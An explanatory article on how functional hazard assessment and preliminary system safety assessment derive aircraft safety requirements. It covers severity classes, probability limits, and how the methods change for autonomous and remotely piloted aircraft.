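# Functional hazard assessment and preliminary system safety assessment for autonomous aircraft

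## How an aircraft's safety requirements are derived

Engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment (FHA) and a preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) early in an aircraft's design, before there is anything to test. In an FHA, they list the functions the aircraft and its systems must perform, work out what would happen if each one went wrong, and grade the outcomes by severity. In a PSSA, they take a proposed design and work out what its parts must achieve to keep the worse outcomes rare enough. The two studies determine much of the finished aircraft, including how many hydraulic supplies it carries and how hard its makers must work to find mistakes in its software. Engineers developed the method for aircraft with pilots on board, and designers now want to apply it to aircraft in which software does some or all of the pilot's work.

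### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a safety rule.

The circular has no entry for "function", although the other terms depend on it. Its earliest version, the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), defined a function as each particular purpose that a system, subsystem, unit or part performs. A function does not specify how that purpose is achieved. For example, "slow the aircraft on the ground" is a function, and pressing the brake discs together with hydraulic fluid is one way to perform it. A system is a defined combination of equipment and other elements that performs one or more functions.

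A failure is an occurrence that affects a component, part or element so that it no longer works as intended. Failures include both loss of function (the brake does not clamp) and malfunction (the brake clamps without a command). An error is a wrong action or omission by flight crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in the requirements, the design or its implementation. Errors may cause failures or make their effects worse, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

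Failures and errors need different safeguards. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out from the service records of similar valves. A wrong line in the braking software is present in every aircraft of the type from the first flight, and it causes harm whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. Engineers have no comparable rate for it to use in a calculation. They therefore treat failures with spare equipment and probabilities, and errors with development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences could be worse.

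A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors contributed to. Engineers assess it for a given phase of flight, considering adverse conditions such as bad weather and outside events such as a bird strike. Losing the brakes while landing on a wet runway is therefore a different failure condition from losing them at the gate. Some failures produce no failure condition because they do not change what the aircraft can do.

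A safety requirement is a condition the design must meet to achieve a safety objective or satisfy a constraint set in the safety process. An example is "The wheel brakes must still work after the loss of either hydraulic supply."

### From function to requirement

The assessments run from the whole aircraft down to its parts and then back up. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* (Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, NASA Ames Research Center) places them along the two arms of a V, with proposed designs assessed on the way down and finished designs on the way up.

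| Step | What engineers start from | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-level FHA | Functions of the whole aircraft | Failure conditions, each with a severity class |
| Preliminary aircraft safety assessment | Those failure conditions and a proposed division of the work among systems | Safety requirements on each system and on the independence between systems |
| System-level FHA | Functions of one system | That system's failure conditions, each with a severity class |
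| PSSA | Those failure conditions, the requirements from above and a proposed system design | Safety requirements on the system's parts |
| Design and build | All the requirements so far | Hardware and software, with test results and failure data |
| System safety assessment (SSA) | The finished system and its data | Evidence on whether the system meets its requirements |
| Aircraft safety assessment | All the SSAs together | The same evidence for the aircraft as a whole |

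Braking is the standard teaching example. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* starts from six functions of an aircraft, such as controlling thrust, controlling the flight path and controlling the aircraft on the ground. Control on the ground divides into smaller functions, including deceleration. Engineers then consider how deceleration could go wrong. The aircraft might lose the ability to slow down, keep only part of it, or slow down unintentionally, which is a nuisance while taxiing and dangerous just before lift-off. This analysis doesn't depend on how the aircraft will stop, so engineers can do it before choosing brakes.

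Engineers first take that choice into account in the preliminary aircraft safety assessment. Suppose the designers propose wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The engineers look for the combinations of lost systems that would leave the aircraft unable to stop, and they divide the safety requirement among the systems. They also look for anything that the systems have in common. The FAA mentions a hydraulic brake line whose failure also affects the spoilers, which means that two systems that looked independent both rely on one pipe. Under the FAA's definition, any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, so the engineers would probably require the two systems to be separated.

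The system-level FHA repeats the exercise for the wheel brakes alone and adds new failure conditions. Wheel brakes also help to steer, when the pilot brakes harder on one side, and they hold the parked aircraft still. The FHA therefore lists braking on one side only as a separate failure condition. It also lists an unnoticed loss of braking separately, because a crew that learns of the loss in the air can still choose a longer runway, which is no longer possible at touchdown.

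For the PSSA, the engineers need a proposed brake system, such as one with two hydraulic supplies and a computer that turns the pilot's pedal pressure into brake pressure. They trace "loss of all wheel braking" down a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the computer alone can cause the loss, they write a requirement for a second channel or a backup that bypasses the computer. They also set limits on how often each channel may fail and how rigorously its software must be developed. At this stage, the change requires some redrawing. In the SSA, after the build, they replace the failure limits with the failure rates of the actual parts and check whether the calculated probability of losing all wheel braking is still acceptable.

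In practice, these steps often overlap. SAE International's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* follows the same case from the aircraft through the wheel brake system to the brake computer, but cautions that companies often develop all three levels at once. The FAA likewise expects engineers to update the FHA as the design develops.

Whatever the order, if the FHA misses a failure condition or underrates its severity, the requirements derived from it will be wrong. Mbaye and colleagues point out that engineers can then test and verify a system rigorously and still end up with poor safety, because they have tested it against the wrong requirements. The later steps don't guarantee that anyone will catch the mistake.

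Under a separate rule on brakes, no single failure in the brake system may more than double the braked stopping distance. The FAA exempts the failures covered by that rule from the general analysis on the grounds that they could happen in such diverse circumstances that no structured method could determine their outcome or frequency. Using a fixed limit in place of that analysis is a useful precedent for assessing aircraft whose surroundings are hard to describe in advance.

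### The rule and the guidance behind it

The binding rule for transport category airplanes, which include airliners, is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Under this rule, the more severe a failure condition is, the less likely it must be. Severity classes range from no safety effect to catastrophic, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS-25.1309, and the FAA aligned its severity classes with the European ones in 2024.

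Most of the industry meets the rule by following two handbooks from SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries. Both were revised in December 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, from requirements to verification. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessments themselves, and applies to small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers as well as airliners. Its European equivalent is ED-135. The FAA recognises the SAE methods as valid when engineers apply them correctly, but a company may use another method if it can justify it.

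ARP4761A does not cover security threats, and it leaves the assessment of aircraft already in service to other documents. Both omissions matter for aircraft that depend on software and radio links. Certification does not resolve every safety question either. A scope note on GlobalSpec for a worked brake example lists the wheel brake FHA among the documents that go to the regulator, but includes the warning that "Safety and Certification are not synonymous terms."

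For years the FAA evaluated aircraft systems against a "single fault" criterion. In 1982 the FAA called that name a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and faults that follow from other faults. As systems grew more complex and more depended on them, the agency rewrote the rule in 1970 to cover multiple faults and the simultaneous loss of functions in separate systems. Engineers then had to judge which combinations of faults were too unlikely to matter, and they could not always do so from tests and past experience.

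In its 1982 circular, the FAA created a common scale by attaching figures to the words that the rule already used. It followed the approach of British authorities, who had set numerical targets for the Concorde in the 1960s. "Extremely improbable", for instance, came to mean a probability on the order of one in a billion or less, normally per flight hour. The FAA meant the figures to support the judgement of its engineers and pilots, not replace it, and repeats this point in the 2024 version. It also kept the ban on catastrophic single failures, however low their calculated probability. The FAA was already concerned in 1982 that errors in the specifications and computer programs of digital equipment might cause failure conditions.

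### Who handles the unexpected

Aircraft have used automation for decades, so automation alone does not explain why autonomous aircraft would complicate this process. Aerospace America's *Scaling Autonomy* distinguishes autonomy from automation by delegated authority. Automation executes a defined task, while an autonomous system may choose how to act toward a goal within set bounds. For safety assessment, it is more practical to ask who must notice an unexpected event and who must respond to it.

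The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) answers this task by task, on the ground that "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a phrase to set requirements by. It sorts automation into four categories:

- Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to correct it or take over.
- Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the rest.
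- Autonomous automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

An automatic brake that holds a chosen deceleration until the pilot presses the pedals is supervised. Software that decides whether a runway is too slippery to land on is autonomous if nobody can overrule it, even if it uses the same brakes. Such software must therefore respond appropriately to every operating condition it could meet. Automation in a situation nobody planned for usually stops and waits for human help, according to a 2010 talk by Chad Frost cited in slides hosted by the National Academies, but an aeroplane on final approach cannot stop and wait.

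It is unsettled how far the industry will take autonomy. According to The Air Current, EASA's roadmap for artificial intelligence leads to fully autonomous airliners after 2050, while the FAA assumes no such progression. A single aircraft may therefore combine tasks from several of the four categories for a long time.

### From pilot training to design

Regulators currently assure an aircraft's design and its operation separately, as Blanks, Cook and colleagues describe in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM. Design assurance achieves safety through the way companies design and produce an aircraft, and operational safety assurance through procedures for making decisions in flight and the training of the people who carry them out. The paper argues that parts of the two have to be combined when software makes those decisions.

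A pilot who meets a severe storm is expected to deal with it. Mbaye and colleagues note that a pilot's failure to see the danger is traditionally labelled human error and treated as a matter of pilot qualification. Without a pilot, recognising and avoiding dangerous weather becomes a function of the aircraft. That function needs its own entry in the FHA, with failure conditions and severity classes, and engineers must design equipment that meets the resulting requirements. The same applies to judging a wet runway or choosing where to divert. Severity grading also changes, because with nobody on board, the severity of losing the aircraft may depend mainly on whether it comes down over a town or open country.

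Some of what a pilot contributes is harder to write down as a function. In an emergency that demands immediate action, US rules allow the pilot in command to deviate from the rules as far as the emergency requires. Blanks and colleagues observe that this authority belongs to the pilot alone, not to the company that operates the aircraft. They suggest that regulators might approve certain deviations in advance, as contingency procedures. That would work for foreseen emergencies, but the FAA acknowledges that aircraft occasionally meet conditions their designers and operators did not anticipate, and that the pilot has to manage them with whatever is available. Engineers work from a list of functions when they draw up an FHA, and the ability to handle unforeseen conditions is difficult to include in such a list.

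NASA researchers are trying to adapt the existing process to autonomous aircraft. Morris and Brat (2025) describe a project that carefully modifies ARP4754B and ARP4761A in consultation with the FAA and industry. This is a reasonable place to start because the sequence of assessments does not require a pilot, although much of the evidence engineers have used in it assumes there is one. What the assessments can establish about an autonomous aircraft depends largely on whether engineers can compile a sufficiently complete list of the ways its functions can fail.

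## Listing what can go wrong for each function, flight phase and operating mode

Engineers write an FHA as a table with one failure condition per row. The columns record the function, how it fails, the flight phase, external conditions, who or what is in control, the effect, the severity class and the assumptions behind that class. Deciding which rows the table needs is the difficult part. The FAA lets engineers use service experience, engineering and operational judgement, or a top-down examination of each function. Autonomous aircraft have little service experience, so their designers rely mostly on judgement and top-down examination.

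### Filling in the table

The engineers start with a list of functions. A new type of aircraft may need functions and flight phases that older lists lack. *Guidance on conducting an AFHA and PASA for a VTOL* (2026), from the European standards body EUROCAE, is current industry guidance for aircraft that take off and land vertically. It works through a generic example because these aircraft have highly integrated functions and new flight phases.

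Next, the engineers apply a fixed set of failure types to each function: total loss, partial loss, wrong output, unwanted activation, acting too early and acting too late. The braking example already covered most of these, with braking on only one side as the wrong output. Timing adds two more rows, one for brakes that clamp before the wheels touch the runway and one for brakes that respond two seconds after the command. Each failure type has an announced version, in which the crew or the aircraft's computers have detected the failure, and an unannounced version.

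Engineers also call these prompts guidewords, a term from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team of experts considers what would happen if part of a process deviated from its intended behaviour. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, applied guidewords to an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance. Most of their guidewords match the list above, but they added "conflicting", which is useful when software may receive commands from several sources at once.

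Partial loss is hard to record in a single row because a function can lose any fraction of its capability. Markov (2022), in *A Framework for Integrating Advanced Air Mobility Vehicle Development, Safety and Certification*, treats the loss as a continuous quantity and examines how steeply an aircraft with electric propulsion could still climb after losing 50% of its thrust, either during take-off or in cruise. Engineers can use such results to put the boundary between two severity classes where the effect on the aircraft changes.

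The engineers then combine each failure with the flight phase, the environment and the operating mode. Six failure types, each announced or unannounced, in three operating modes and two kinds of visibility, give 72 candidate rows for one function in one flight phase. Many of these make no sense or have the same effect as another row, and engineers can merge them. The FAA also limits the list by asking only for combinations of aggravating and alleviating factors that engineers expect to occur together.

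Flight phase deserves its own column even when it adds many rows. If a failure condition matters only during landing, the FAA wants engineers to evaluate the risk during landing. They may not make the risk look lower by averaging it over hours of cruise.

For each remaining row, the engineers describe the effects on the aircraft, its crew, other occupants and people outside, and choose a severity class. The classes for failures that affect safety are, in rising order, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. An effect may be milder if another system still performs the same function, or if the crew can recognise the failure and respond. Where the engineers count on the crew, the FAA asks them to also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. When the effects are complex, the engineers may need tests or simulation to decide the class.

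A table built one function at a time can understate the danger of combined failures. The FAA warns that failure conditions that are minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic together. Engineers therefore compare each function with the system's other functions and with related functions in other systems. This comparison matters more as designers put more functions on shared computers and sensors.

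Finally, the engineers write down the assumptions behind each class and how they will check them. EUROCONTROL's *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2004), a manual from the organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, explains that a record of why engineers made a decision lets their successors tell whether a later change invalidates it. The manual also calls for a review of how sensitive the resulting safety objectives are to the assumptions. In the EUROCAE example, engineers begin without any system-level analysis, so they validate their assumptions in a second iteration, once that analysis exists.

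### A notional aeroplane in three modes

A hypothetical cargo aeroplane normally flies with nobody on board. On final approach, a camera system supplies the aeroplane's position relative to the runway. A model trained on images finds the runway in each picture, and conventional software converts the result into a distance, a sideways offset and a height. The autopilot steers by these figures until touchdown. The approach passes over houses and crosses a busy road just short of the runway.

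The function is "provide position relative to the runway on final approach". It mentions neither the camera nor the model. The aeroplane has three operating modes:

- Pilot on board, monitoring. During the first months of service, a pilot sits in the cockpit, watches the approach through the window and can take over the controls.
- Remote pilot, supervising. A pilot on the ground watches the instruments and the camera picture over a radio link. This pilot can order a go-around, in which the aeroplane abandons the approach and climbs away, but the link is too slow for landing by hand.
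- Link lost. Nobody can intervene, and the aeroplane lands itself under a contingency plan that the operator loaded before take-off.

The notional rows below assume the lowest visibility in which the aeroplane may make the approach.

| Failure condition | Pilot on board | Remote pilot | Link lost | Main assumption and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, announced | Minor: pilot lands by eye or goes around | Major: pilot orders a go-around and must arrange another way to land | Hazardous: aeroplane goes around and comes down in an emergency area | Aeroplane can reach an empty area by satellite navigation; route survey, flight test |
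| Total loss, unannounced: the last position stays on the output | Major: pilot sees the aeroplane drift and takes over | Hazardous: pilot may notice late | Catastrophic: autopilot steers by an old position | Pilots notice frozen figures in time; simulator trials |
| Partial loss, announced: position accurate to 10 metres instead of 2 | Minor: pilot lands by eye | Minor: pilot orders a go-around and a second attempt | Major: aeroplane diverts to a wider runway | Fuel and a wider runway are available; check of each flight plan |
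| Wrong output, unannounced: reported height 30 metres too great | Hazardous: pilot has seconds to see the error | Catastrophic: pilot's display shows a normal approach | Catastrophic: aeroplane hits the ground short of the runway | Ground station has no independent height display; design review |
| Unwanted activation: a position appears during a go-around and the autopilot descends again | Major: pilot takes over | Hazardous: pilot must repeat the order close to the ground | Catastrophic: aeroplane descends with no runway ahead | Autopilot accepts a position in any phase; review of its logic |
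| Too late: position is one second old | Major: pilot corrects the landing | Hazardous: heavy landing, with no time to intervene | Hazardous: heavy landing | Aeroplane stays on the runway after a heavy landing; simulated landings with the delay |

The equipment failure is the same across each row, but the severity class changes because different people are available to notice the failure and respond. None of the six failure conditions is catastrophic with a pilot on board, one is catastrophic with a remote pilot, and three are catastrophic when the link is lost.

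A remote pilot is little better than none when the camera system reports the wrong height. If the reported height is 30 metres too great on a three-degree approach, the autopilot descends until the reported height is correct, which puts the aeroplane on a path 30 metres too low. That path meets the ground about 570 metres before the intended touchdown point. If the touchdown point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, the aeroplane hits the ground about 270 metres short of the runway, near the road. The remote pilot's height display uses the same camera system, so it shows nothing unusual, and the pilot has only a flat picture from which to judge height.

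The late position has the same class in both modes for a different reason. At 60 metres per second, a position that is one second old is wrong by 60 metres along the approach and by about three metres in height. The height error matters little at the start of the approach but matters just before touchdown, when the autopilot raises the nose to soften the landing. A remote pilot who saw the problem then might still be unable to act in time.

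Some classes depend heavily on the assumptions, so an FHA for one airport may be wrong for another. If there were no empty emergency area within reach, an announced total loss with the link lost would leave the aeroplane with no safe way to land. The FAA normally classifies a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. If the approach crossed only farmland, however, engineers might argue for lower classes in the link-lost column.

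Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a notional FHA for a similar landing system. They classify "runway not detected" as major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches, whereas the FAA's scale sets limits per flight hour. The classification is plausible for their design because conventional systems monitor and bound the learned component's output, and the component doesn't move the controls directly. Their table has no column for operating mode, but in the cargo aeroplane an announced failure to find the runway is major only while a remote pilot is supervising. The table also has no row for a runway detected in the wrong place, which in the cargo aeroplane could produce the most dangerous of the six conditions.

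### FHA in aircraft design and in air traffic management

Engineers in air traffic management use the name FHA for a different study. An aircraft FHA identifies failure conditions of the aircraft's functions, while theirs identifies hazards that arise in operating a system of people, procedures and equipment, on the ground and in the air. According to EUROCONTROL's *Functional Hazard Assessment*, the purpose is to determine how safe the system needs to be. Analysts ideally do this work before functions are allocated to people, procedures or equipment. They judge the effects of each hazard on operations, including aircraft operations, and set a maximum frequency for it.

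This kind of hazard can occur even when all the equipment is working. If a pilot mishears an instruction and turns left instead of right, an air traffic analyst records an incorrect response to the instruction. In an aircraft FHA, this is a crew error, and no aircraft function has failed. The wrong height in the cargo aeroplane is a failure condition in the aircraft FHA, but an air traffic analyst would treat it as one of several possible causes of the aircraft leaving its cleared path.

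The two studies overlap more when software takes over from the pilot. Downes and Chung observe that unmanned aircraft blur the boundaries between the roles of the avionics, the data links, the ground station, the operator and air traffic control. Their table includes the flight phase and the class of airspace, as well as causes, consequences and protective measures. In one row, an unmanned aircraft and a light aircraft approach the same visual reporting point at the same altitude in marginal visibility, and the light aircraft's pilot is unaware of the conflict. Applying the guideword "no" to the avoidance command gives a case where the unmanned aircraft fails to detect the other aircraft and does not manoeuvre.

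Downes and Chung derive two requirements from this row. The collision avoidance system must keep the aircraft at least 500 feet away horizontally, and it must not rely on air traffic control to do so. Engineers who study only the aircraft could easily miss the second requirement, because they might assume that a controller would step in.

### The 2005 EUROCONTROL study

*Functional Hazard Assessment/Preliminary System Safety Assessment (FHA/PSSA) Report for Military UAV* (Stoker and Simpson, 2005), written for EUROCONTROL, applies the air traffic version of the method to aircraft without a pilot on board. At the time, most European military unmanned aircraft flew either in airspace segregated from other traffic or over the sea under special arrangements. A task force had drafted 26 specifications, optional for each state, for flying them among other aircraft. Stoker and Simpson derived safety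 requirements independently and checked the draft specifications against them. They compared unmanned flights with manned military flights, so most of their requirements are relative to manned flight.

The analysis centred on separation provision, which means keeping an aircraft at least a minimum distance from other traffic and obstacles. Either a controller or the pilot does this, depending on the airspace and flight rules. Collision avoidance is a different function, used when separation has failed. At a two-day workshop in Brussels, 19 participants, including military pilots and controllers, helped identify the hazards. Only one participant was listed as having expertise in flying unmanned aircraft.

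The guidewords were loss, error, intentional deviation, too early and too late, with "other" as a check for completeness. "Intentional deviation" covers cases such as a pilot ignoring a controller's instruction because the collision avoidance system has issued a different one. It is also useful for autonomous aircraft, since there may be good reason to design their software to deviate from an instruction, and the controller still has to know when it does.

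The workshop produced 15 hazards, which the analysts reduced to nine. They reclassified an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre as a cause of intentional deviation. They treated the loss of coordination between control units, and missing or incorrect information, as causes of other hazards. They dropped errors and delays in coordination, reasoning that the process would be the same with unmanned aircraft.

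Six of the remaining hazards apply when a controller is responsible for separation. The pilot may be unable to comply with an instruction, respond incorrectly, deviate intentionally or respond late, or the controller's service may be lost or wrong. The other three apply when the pilot is responsible for separation and provides it wrongly, too late or not at all. None involves an action taken too early, although "too early" was one of the guidewords.

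All nine hazards also exist with manned aircraft, and Stoker and Simpson found none unique to unmanned ones. This result depends partly on how broadly they worded the hazards. "Inability to comply" covers both an incapacitated pilot and a broken control station. The differences appear in the 27 fault trees, three for each hazard: one for a manned aircraft, one for a remotely piloted aircraft and one for an aircraft flying autonomously. Four of the hazards illustrate the pattern:

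| Hazard | Main causes, manned | Added with a remote pilot | Main causes, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability to comply with an instruction | Pilot incapacitated; aircraft system failure | Control station failure | Contingency plan missing or incorrect; aircraft system failure |
| Late response to an instruction | Pilot slow or misunderstands; limits of aircraft performance | Delay in the control link | Contingency plan corrupted; limits of aircraft performance |
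| Pilot's separation lost | Pilot incapacitated or unaware of the situation; aircraft does not respond | Failure of the control station or of the system that informs the pilot | Aircraft does not carry out its contingency plan |
| Pilot's separation wrong | Pilot misjudges the situation; altimeter or navigation error | Error in the control station's display | Contingency plan corrupted or incorrect |

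In the fault trees for autonomous operation, the contingency plan largely takes the pilot's place. This is reasonable for an aircraft that follows a stored route after losing its link. But even a correct plan could bring the aircraft close to traffic the planners did not foresee, and the tree for wrong separation has no branch for this. Stoker and Simpson require autonomous separation systems to be as effective as a pilot, but they trace that requirement to their functional model, not to a fault tree. Fault trees for an aircraft that perceives its surroundings with cameras and a learned component would need branches for traffic that it misses or misjudges.

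The autonomous trees also assume that a detectable loss of the control link comes first, so the hazard requires both that loss and another problem, such as a faulty plan. Stoker and Simpson could assume this because they excluded flights that deliberately give up the link. If an aircraft normally flies without supervision, the faulty plan alone is enough to cause the hazard, and analysts cannot count the link's reliability in the aircraft's favour.

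To study the consequences, Stoker and Simpson drew event trees, which start from a hazard and branch at each opportunity to prevent an accident. When an aircraft cannot comply with an instruction, there are five such opportunities: the pilot may tell the controller, the controller may notice without being told, the controller may issue new instructions, another aircraft may take avoiding action, and collision avoidance systems may help. The workshop participants thought that remote pilots might do better than pilots on board at some of these steps, because they could have more information and more ways to contact the controller. This was expert opinion, and Stoker and Simpson note that not all unmanned aircraft have the necessary tools.

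They drew no event trees for autonomous flight, but they stated that the pilot's mitigations would disappear, along with the controller's in most cases. As a notional example, suppose that each of the five opportunities fails one time in ten, independently of the others. With all five in place, about one hazard in 920 leads to an accident. Without the pilot's report, but with a controller who can still notice the problem and redirect other traffic, the figure is about one in 530. With only the other aircraft and the collision avoidance systems left, it is one in 100. The hazard is the same in all three cases, so a finding that unmanned aircraft introduce no new hazards is little guide to the risk.

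The study produced 53 safety requirements. There were 26 functional requirements, ten for functions that mitigate a hazard and 17 on how often failures and errors may occur. Stoker and Simpson judged that the draft specifications covered the analysis adequately overall, but found eight requirements missing and recommended adding them. Four concern the loss of the control link:

- The aircraft must carry a suitable contingency plan.
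- The system must show the pilot that the link is lost and the aircraft is flying autonomously.
- The system must show controllers that the aircraft is flying autonomously.
- The pilot must inform controllers of the loss as soon as possible.

The drafts already covered flying to a contingency plan but did not require the aircraft to carry one. The other four missing requirements deal with limiting alerts that could interrupt an instruction, making pilots and controllers familiar with the aircraft's performance, matching the response time of a pilot on board, and keeping separation and collision avoidance as independent as practicable.

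Many of the 17 requirements on failures and errors use a pilot as the standard. For example, a pre-programmed flight path may be corrupt or incorrect only about as often as the pilot of a manned aircraft fails to follow a separation instruction correctly. Designers cannot test their system against this requirement without knowing how often pilots fail in this way, and Stoker and Simpson give no figure.

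They also recorded eight safety issues. Only one, a review of the analysis against parallel work on common European rules for military traffic, remained formally open. They closed some of the others without solving them. They closed the question of how an unmanned aircraft could match a pilot's ability to see other traffic because it was outside the study's scope, although their requirements call for autonomous collision avoidance as effective as a pilot's. They closed another, on the independence of separation and collision avoidance, after passing feedback to the regulators.

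When discussing event trees, Stoker and Simpson refer the reader to this last issue for another problem, an autonomous aircraft that fails to follow its contingency plan, but the final entry for the issue does not include it. They drew a fault tree for this failure and set a limit on how often it may occur. They did not draw an event tree, so they did not work out how severe its consequences could be.

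## Severity classes and the probability limits attached to them

A failure condition's severity class determines how rare the condition must be. For airliners, each step up from minor makes the limit about a hundred times stricter, so a disagreement over one class can determine whether a design needs a second sensor or another computer. The scale dates from the 1960s and assumes that people are on board. Regulators have since adapted it in different ways for small aeroplanes, air taxis and aircraft without a pilot.

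### The five classes

The FAA defines the severity classes by a failure condition's effects on the aeroplane, the flight crew and everyone else. A failure condition belongs in a class if it has any one of the effects listed for that class.

| Class | Aeroplane | Occupants and others, except flight crew | Flight crew | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or capability | Inconvenience | No extra work | None |
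| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | On the order of 10⁻³ ("probable") |
| Major | Significant loss | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | On the order of 10⁻⁵ ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Large loss | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too much distress or work to perform tasks reliably | On the order of 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") |
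| Catastrophic | Normally destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | On the order of 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") |

Each limit applies to one failure condition and is an average over all the hours that aeroplanes of the type will fly. In a notional fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 75,000 hours in its life, a minor condition exactly at its limit would occur about 75 times on each aeroplane. A major one would affect roughly half the aeroplanes at least once, and a hazardous one would occur seven or eight times in the whole fleet. A catastrophic one would have about a 7% chance of occurring at all. These results fit the FAA's qualitative definitions, which describe an "extremely improbable" condition as one not expected to occur during the life of the entire fleet.

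The FAA treats the probability limits as orders of magnitude. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still satisfy the catastrophic limit, and the agency may accept a higher one in individual cases. It requires no calculation for minor conditions because it regards common industry practice as good enough.

The ban on catastrophic single failures has a few narrow exceptions, such as when the failure is harmful only in extremely remote conditions, or when it is so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen. The agency regards meeting the probability limits as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough to show compliance. The limits are meant only for causes that engineers can treat statistically, which excludes software errors.

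### Where one in a billion comes from

The probability limit for catastrophic failure conditions began as a rough calculation. When British authorities set the standards for Concorde, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's catastrophic failure conditions together should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, but they set no limit for each individual condition.

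Adding up every condition proved onerous. For their general requirements, the authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA still uses this figure but says it is not a goal for the accident rate. It justifies the figure by the acceptable safety that airliners have achieved in service through fail-safe design and a mix of calculation and judgement. A new kind of aircraft has no such record, so its designers need to check whether the three premises still hold.

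The accident rate is the least certain premise, because a new type has no accident history and its designers have to choose an existing kind of aircraft for comparison. If they start from 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, a figure the FAA has used for small single-engined aeroplanes, and leave the other premises alone, the limit becomes 10⁻⁷. Measuring risk per flight hour can also mislead. An air taxi on 15-minute trips lands four times per hour, while an airliner on ten-hour flights lands once in ten hours. If both had the same risk per landing, the air taxi's risk per hour would be 40 times the airliner's.

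The 10% share for systems assumes that pilots and operations account for most accidents. EUROCAE's *UAS / RPAS Airworthiness Certification* (2013), a report on how to adapt the safety rules to unmanned aircraft, recommends a review of this share, because such aircraft are more automated and pilot error may contribute less. If the share rises to 90% and the overall target stays at 10⁻⁶, the allowance for systems grows ninefold, and the limit for each of 100 catastrophic conditions loosens to 9 × 10⁻⁹. The limit loosens because software now does the pilot's work, so the pilot's part of the overall target is reassigned to systems. But the software also adds failure conditions, and if there are now 900 catastrophic ones, the limit returns to 10⁻⁹.

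The figure of 100 conditions was an assumption, and an autonomous aircraft could easily have more. In the earlier cargo aeroplane example, a single function had no catastrophic conditions with a pilot on board and three with the link lost. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each at 10⁻⁹, would have a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the original allowance, even though each condition meets its own limit. The total also depends on how engineers write the FHA. If they split "reported height is wrong" into "too great" and "too small", they get two allowances instead of one. Designers of autonomous aircraft would do well to add up the probabilities of their catastrophic conditions and check the sum against an overall target, as the British authorities first intended.

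### Small aeroplanes and air taxis

For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) repeats the British calculation with different figures. Single-engined aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. The FAA attributed 10% of these accidents to aircraft systems and assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition. Heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents and therefore stricter limits.

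EASA has separate rules for aircraft that take off and land vertically and have more than two rotors, a group that includes most proposed air taxis. Tauszig's *Special Condition VTOL* describes these rules as of July 2024. They define two categories, Enhanced for commercial passenger flights and flights over congested areas such as cities, and Basic for all other flights.

| Aircraft | Catastrophic limit per flight hour |
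|---|---|
| FAA Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁶ |
| FAA Class II: typically several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁷ |
| FAA Class III: typically over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁸ |
| FAA Class IV: typically commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ |
| EASA Basic, up to 1 passenger | 10⁻⁷ |
| EASA Basic, 2 to 6 passengers | 10⁻⁸ |
| EASA Basic, 7 to 9 passengers | 10⁻⁹ |
| EASA Enhanced, up to 9 passengers | 10⁻⁹ |

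The limits for less severe conditions vary too. In the FAA's Class I, the limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for airliners.

EASA made the Basic limits one step stricter than those for small aeroplanes with the same number of passengers. Tauszig explains that the FAA's classes reflect the complexity and reliability of past small aeroplanes, and that the FAA expected new technology to change them. EASA judged the flight controls and rotors of the new aircraft different enough to justify stricter limits. It also wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into the rule, while the ban typically appears only in guidance for conventional small aircraft.

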